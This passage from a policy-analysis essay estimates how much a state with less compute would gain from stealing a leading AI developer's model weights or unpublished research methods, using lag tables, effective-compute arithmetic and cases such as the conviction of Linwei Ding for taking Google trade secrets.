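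| Months after the theft | Lag without theft | Lag if the follower only runs the stolen model | Lag if it also improves the model at half the leader's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 13 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Six months after the theft, a follower that simply runs the stolen model is six months behind, only one month less than if it had stolen nothing. A month later, its own models are as good as the stolen one, so the theft no longer helps. The smaller losses that Kao and Tadepalli found in research-heavy industries may have a similar cause.

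In the last column, the follower improves the stolen model at half the leader's pace, which is a guess. A country that is behind can adopt published methods and learn from the answers of its rival's models, so it may keep up with much less compute. Once it has the leader's newest model, it has to make more of the discoveries itself, with a tenth of the compute for experiments. Even so, improving the model makes the theft useful for a year instead of six months. If the follower could improve it as fast as the leader does, it would stay one month behind.

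Repeated theft would help much more than a single theft. A follower that stole a new model every three months would stay between one and four months behind, even if it never improved the models it stole. Chinese hackers, including APT1, have kept access to victims' networks long enough to steal repeatedly in this way.

The number of copies of a model a country can run depends on its compute. If the leader could run a million copies of its newest model by using all its chips for inference, a follower with a tenth of the compute could run 100,000 copies of the same model. Stealing the weights would not increase that number. If the follower's software got only half as much work out of its chips, it could run 50,000. Six months later, the leader could run a million copies of a better model, even if neither country had added any chips.

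Switching to the stolen model could even reduce the number of copies the follower can run, because Chinese developers try hard to make their own models run on little compute. If the stolen model needed twice as much compute per copy as the follower's own, the follower could run only half as many copies. It might then reserve the stolen model for difficult work and use its own for the rest.

The state could also distil the stolen model into a smaller one, as DeepSeek did with its own R1. The American company could not stop this by closing an account or hiding the model's reasoning. For a state with few chips, this might be one of the most valuable uses of the stolen weights.

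### If the model speeds up AI research

The example so far treats the stolen model as useful but assumes it doesn't change how quickly either country improves its AI, which is no longer realistic. In August 2026 Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's later estimate of Anthropic's pace suggests that a doubling is a reasonable assumption.

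Suppose the newest model doubles the leader's pace from the day of the theft. The follower's benefit depends on what limits its research. If the number of AI researchers and experiments matters most, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute might work only a tenth faster. If a few excellent AI researchers are enough, its pace might double too. The next table shows the position after six months, when the follower has had five months to improve the stolen model. One unit is the progress the leader made in a month before the theft, and zero is the stolen model's ability.

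| Case | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up, no theft | 6 | −1 | 7 |
| No speed-up, theft | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Leader twice as fast, no theft | 12 | −1 | 13 |
| Leader twice as fast, theft speeds up the follower by a tenth | 12 | 2.75 | 9.25 |
| Leader twice as fast, theft doubles the follower's pace | 12 | 5 | 7 |

The theft helps the follower more when AI speeds up research, narrowing the final gap by 3.75 to 6 units, compared with 3.5 without the speed-up. Yet the follower finishes no closer to the leader than it was before the theft, and in the less favourable case it finishes further behind. Stealing the model still makes a large difference, because the follower would otherwise have been 13 units behind.

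The less favourable case may be nearer the truth, because automated AI researchers need chips both to run and to do their experiments. A state with a tenth of the leader's compute has to divide it between the two. But it might give AI research a larger share of its chips than the leader does. American companies need some of their chips to serve customers, while the Chinese government could order several companies to pool their chips for one project.

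Adaptation time also matters more as research accelerates. At the old pace, the leader gains one unit in the month the follower spends getting the stolen model to work. If the leader were improving ten times as fast, it would gain ten units in that month, more than the whole gap before the theft. Greenblatt may be right that AI systems will help thieves adapt stolen models more quickly, but the follower would have to finish in about three days to hold the faster leader's gain to one unit.

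## Would stolen AI research be worth more than stolen weights?

Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, whereas stolen research helps it build the next ones. For a state with a tenth of its rival's compute, the weights would probably be worth more at first, because they are the result of a training run that the state lacks the compute for. Research becomes more valuable as the thief gets more compute to apply it. Employees committed most of the known thefts of AI research, and nobody has publicly linked any of those thefts to a working Chinese model.

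### What the secrets consist of

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training and running AI models, and a thief can learn very little about them from the weights.

| Secret | What it contains | What a thief needs to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | The settings and order of each training stage, and which experiments failed | Chips for training, and researchers who can adjust the recipe |
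| Data mixture | Which kinds of text go into training, and in what proportions | The text itself, or the means to produce it |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Practice tasks that grade a model's attempts automatically | Chips, and a model that sometimes succeeds |
| Chip and cluster software | Programs that make thousands of chips work as one machine | The same chips, or a lot of rewriting |

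The environments may be the easiest of these to use. A typical one is a copy of a buggy program with tests that pass only once the bug is fixed, and it runs on a thief's computers much as it did on the owner's. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most of the recent gains in training efficiency. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including these environments.

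The record of failed experiments could be just as valuable to a developer with few chips. Suppose the leader tests 50 changes to its training method and finds that three help. A rival with the results can test only those three and save the compute that the other 47 tests would have taken.

Methods for running models with less compute would also help such a state. If a stolen technique halved the compute each copy of a model needs, the state could run twice as many copies on the same chips, which stolen weights alone would not allow.

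### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account from about May 2022 to April 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card that carries data between machines. These secrets concern how to build and run data centres, and the department did not list any model weights among them.

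While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions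 stood, although the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a fine and cover Google's losses of about $189,000. The fine was $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), but $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

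No public evidence shows that anyone in China built anything from the files. Prosecutors presented plans and investor pitches, but no machine. In October the United States imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, an investor in Chinese start-ups, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). But the sanctions don't establish that Zhisuan gained anything, because the law behind them covers foreigners who take part in a significant theft as well as those who benefit from one.

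Even a well-organised company would have found much of this material hard to use. Google's software runs on chips that Zhisuan didn't have. China's main difficulty with AI chips is manufacturing enough of them, which design documents would not solve. The parts about coordinating thousands of chips might have been more useful to a company building large clusters from Chinese chips, once its engineers had rewritten the programs.

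### Hackers and insiders

Insiders were also responsible for the best-known thefts of self-driving technology. Xiaolang Zhang, an Apple employee, pleaded guilty to stealing from the company. Tesla sued its former employee Guangzhi Cao in 2019 after he left for the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. Cao admitted copying source code for Tesla's driver-assistance system to his personal cloud account but denied using it at Xpeng, and the two sides later settled. Not every alleged thief has a link to China. In 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying secrets about its Grok models while he was preparing to join OpenAI.

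The clearest known hack of AI research took place at OpenAI in early 2023. The New York Times reported the following year that an intruder got into the company's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and its executives believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The hackers who took Google source code in the 2009–10 operation got in after an employee clicked a link in a message, according to ITIF, but that theft predates the current generation of AI. Chinese groups were targeting AI companies again in the autumn of 2026, though that doesn't mean they obtained any research.

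These few cases probably overstate the share of insiders, because an employee in California leaves records on company computers and can be arrested, while a hacker in Nanjing may go unnoticed and is beyond the reach of American courts.

One chip case offers an example of proof that stolen technology was used in China. Wei Pang and Hao Zhang worked for the American companies Avago and Skyworks, which made radio filters for wireless devices. They took the technology to Tianjin University, which set up its own production. Avago found out when Pang's former boss visited his laboratory there and recognised the company's technology. Before leaving, Zhang had suggested staying in the United States long enough to "master the technology", so he evidently didn't think that documents alone would be enough.

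### Stolen methods as extra compute

A better training method acts like extra compute. If it lets a developer reach the same test score with half the calculations, each of the developer's chips in effect does twice the work. Researchers call the combined quantity effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Estimates of how fast methods improve differ widely. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an older study of 231 language models, which found that the requirement halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year.

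The lowest and highest estimates measure somewhat different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at only 1.6-fold a year, but it counts gains from algorithms alone and leaves out better data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how much less compute later developers need to reach a level that someone else has already reached, which includes gains from every source.

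The multiplier from six months of progress is the square root of the multiplier from a year. In the table below, a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and uses methods six months older.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Value of six months' secrets | Leader's advantage in effective compute before the theft | Leader's advantage after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 1.3× | 13× | 10× |
| 2.7× | 1.6× | 16× | 10× |
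| 6× | 2.4× | 24× | 10× |
| 10× | 3.2× | 32× | 10× |
| 60× | 7.7× | 77× | 10× |

At the tenfold rate, stealing the leader's methods would help the follower as much as tripling its training chips. But the leader uses the same methods on ten times as many chips, so the follower would still have a tenth of the leader's effective compute. Stolen weights would help more at first. The leader trained its newest model with both better methods and more compute, and the follower would have needed 32 times as much compute as it has to train an equally good model with its own methods.

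But the weights provide that benefit only once, while the methods improve every model the follower trains until it would have discovered them anyway. If the two sides had equal compute, the weights and the methods would both be worth 3.2× at first, so the methods would be the better thing to steal.

Stealing six months of secrets also saves the follower less than six months, because leaders improve their models with more compute as well as better methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also grows tenfold a year, effective compute grows fiftyfold a year. At that pace, the theft cuts the follower's lag by three and a half months, from about ten and a half months to seven.

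The follower could learn some of the research it would steal by reading published work. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated efficiency gains shared across developers from those specific to one company. The shared gains alone cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of that period. Stealing research helps the follower only if other developers haven't yet published it or worked it out for themselves, so the multipliers in the table are probably too high.

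Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models. Company methods mattered more for smaller models, where some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others to get the same score. So stolen methods might be more useful to a state for making good cheap models than for overtaking the leader. But the data are mostly from before reasoning models spread, and the main result depends on a single test of general knowledge and reasoning.

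### How much of it could a rival absorb?

Chinese developers are much better prepared to use stolen AI research than China's aircraft industry was to use the F-35 files, because they already train large models and publish their own methods. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2011 and later hired a former head of Stanford's AI laboratory to run its research there.

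But the more skilled these developers are, the less the secrets are worth to them. A team that can understand a stolen method in a week might have invented it within a few months, especially once it knew a competitor had succeeded.

Undocumented judgement is harder to steal. A training recipe may give the proportion of computer code in the data but not the reason for it, or what to change when a larger model starts to behave oddly. Mertens and colleagues found that, within the same company, models near the top in efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those near the bottom. Some of this difference arises because developers tune models for different purposes. But if having a company's methods were enough, one would expect its own models to be more alike in efficiency.

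Delay also reduces the value of stolen methods. Many training programs depend on the memory and connections of particular chips, so a Chinese developer might have to rework them for Huawei's. If this took three months, the developer would have found half of the six months' improvements itself by then, and the multiplier would fall from 3.2 to 1.8.

A method may also give a smaller efficiency gain to a developer with less compute. In experiments reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a very small training run and 26 times less in a run 30 times as large. If a new method followed the same pattern and cut compute needs tenfold for the leader, it would cut them about fourfold for a follower with a tenth of the compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications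 of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that past methods would have seemed far less impressive if developers hadn't kept adding compute.

Applying this to today's largest models is risky, because the paper extends its results to more than 100,000 times the compute used in its experiments. Epoch AI also points out that models improved in the year before it wrote, even though training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. Stolen data and practice tasks might therefore be useful even to a developer that can't afford the largest training runs.

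### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

Anthropic evidently thinks that competitors could quickly use some of its research. It gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up its work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

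This is only evidence of what Anthropic believes the secrets are worth. A company loses little by redacting too much, and Anthropic may also have wanted to hide its plans or weaknesses. But METR adds that some of the redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing sensitive information, which suggests some of the secrets are short and simple. A rival could learn such a secret in an afternoon, and an employee could pass it on from memory.

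Faster research would also make a six-month lead in methods more valuable. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled covers overall improvement, not training efficiency alone. If training efficiency also improved twice as fast as in Epoch AI's best guess, stealing six months of methods would multiply the follower's effective compute by ten instead of about three. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would have a hundredth of the leader's effective compute before the theft and a tenth afterward.
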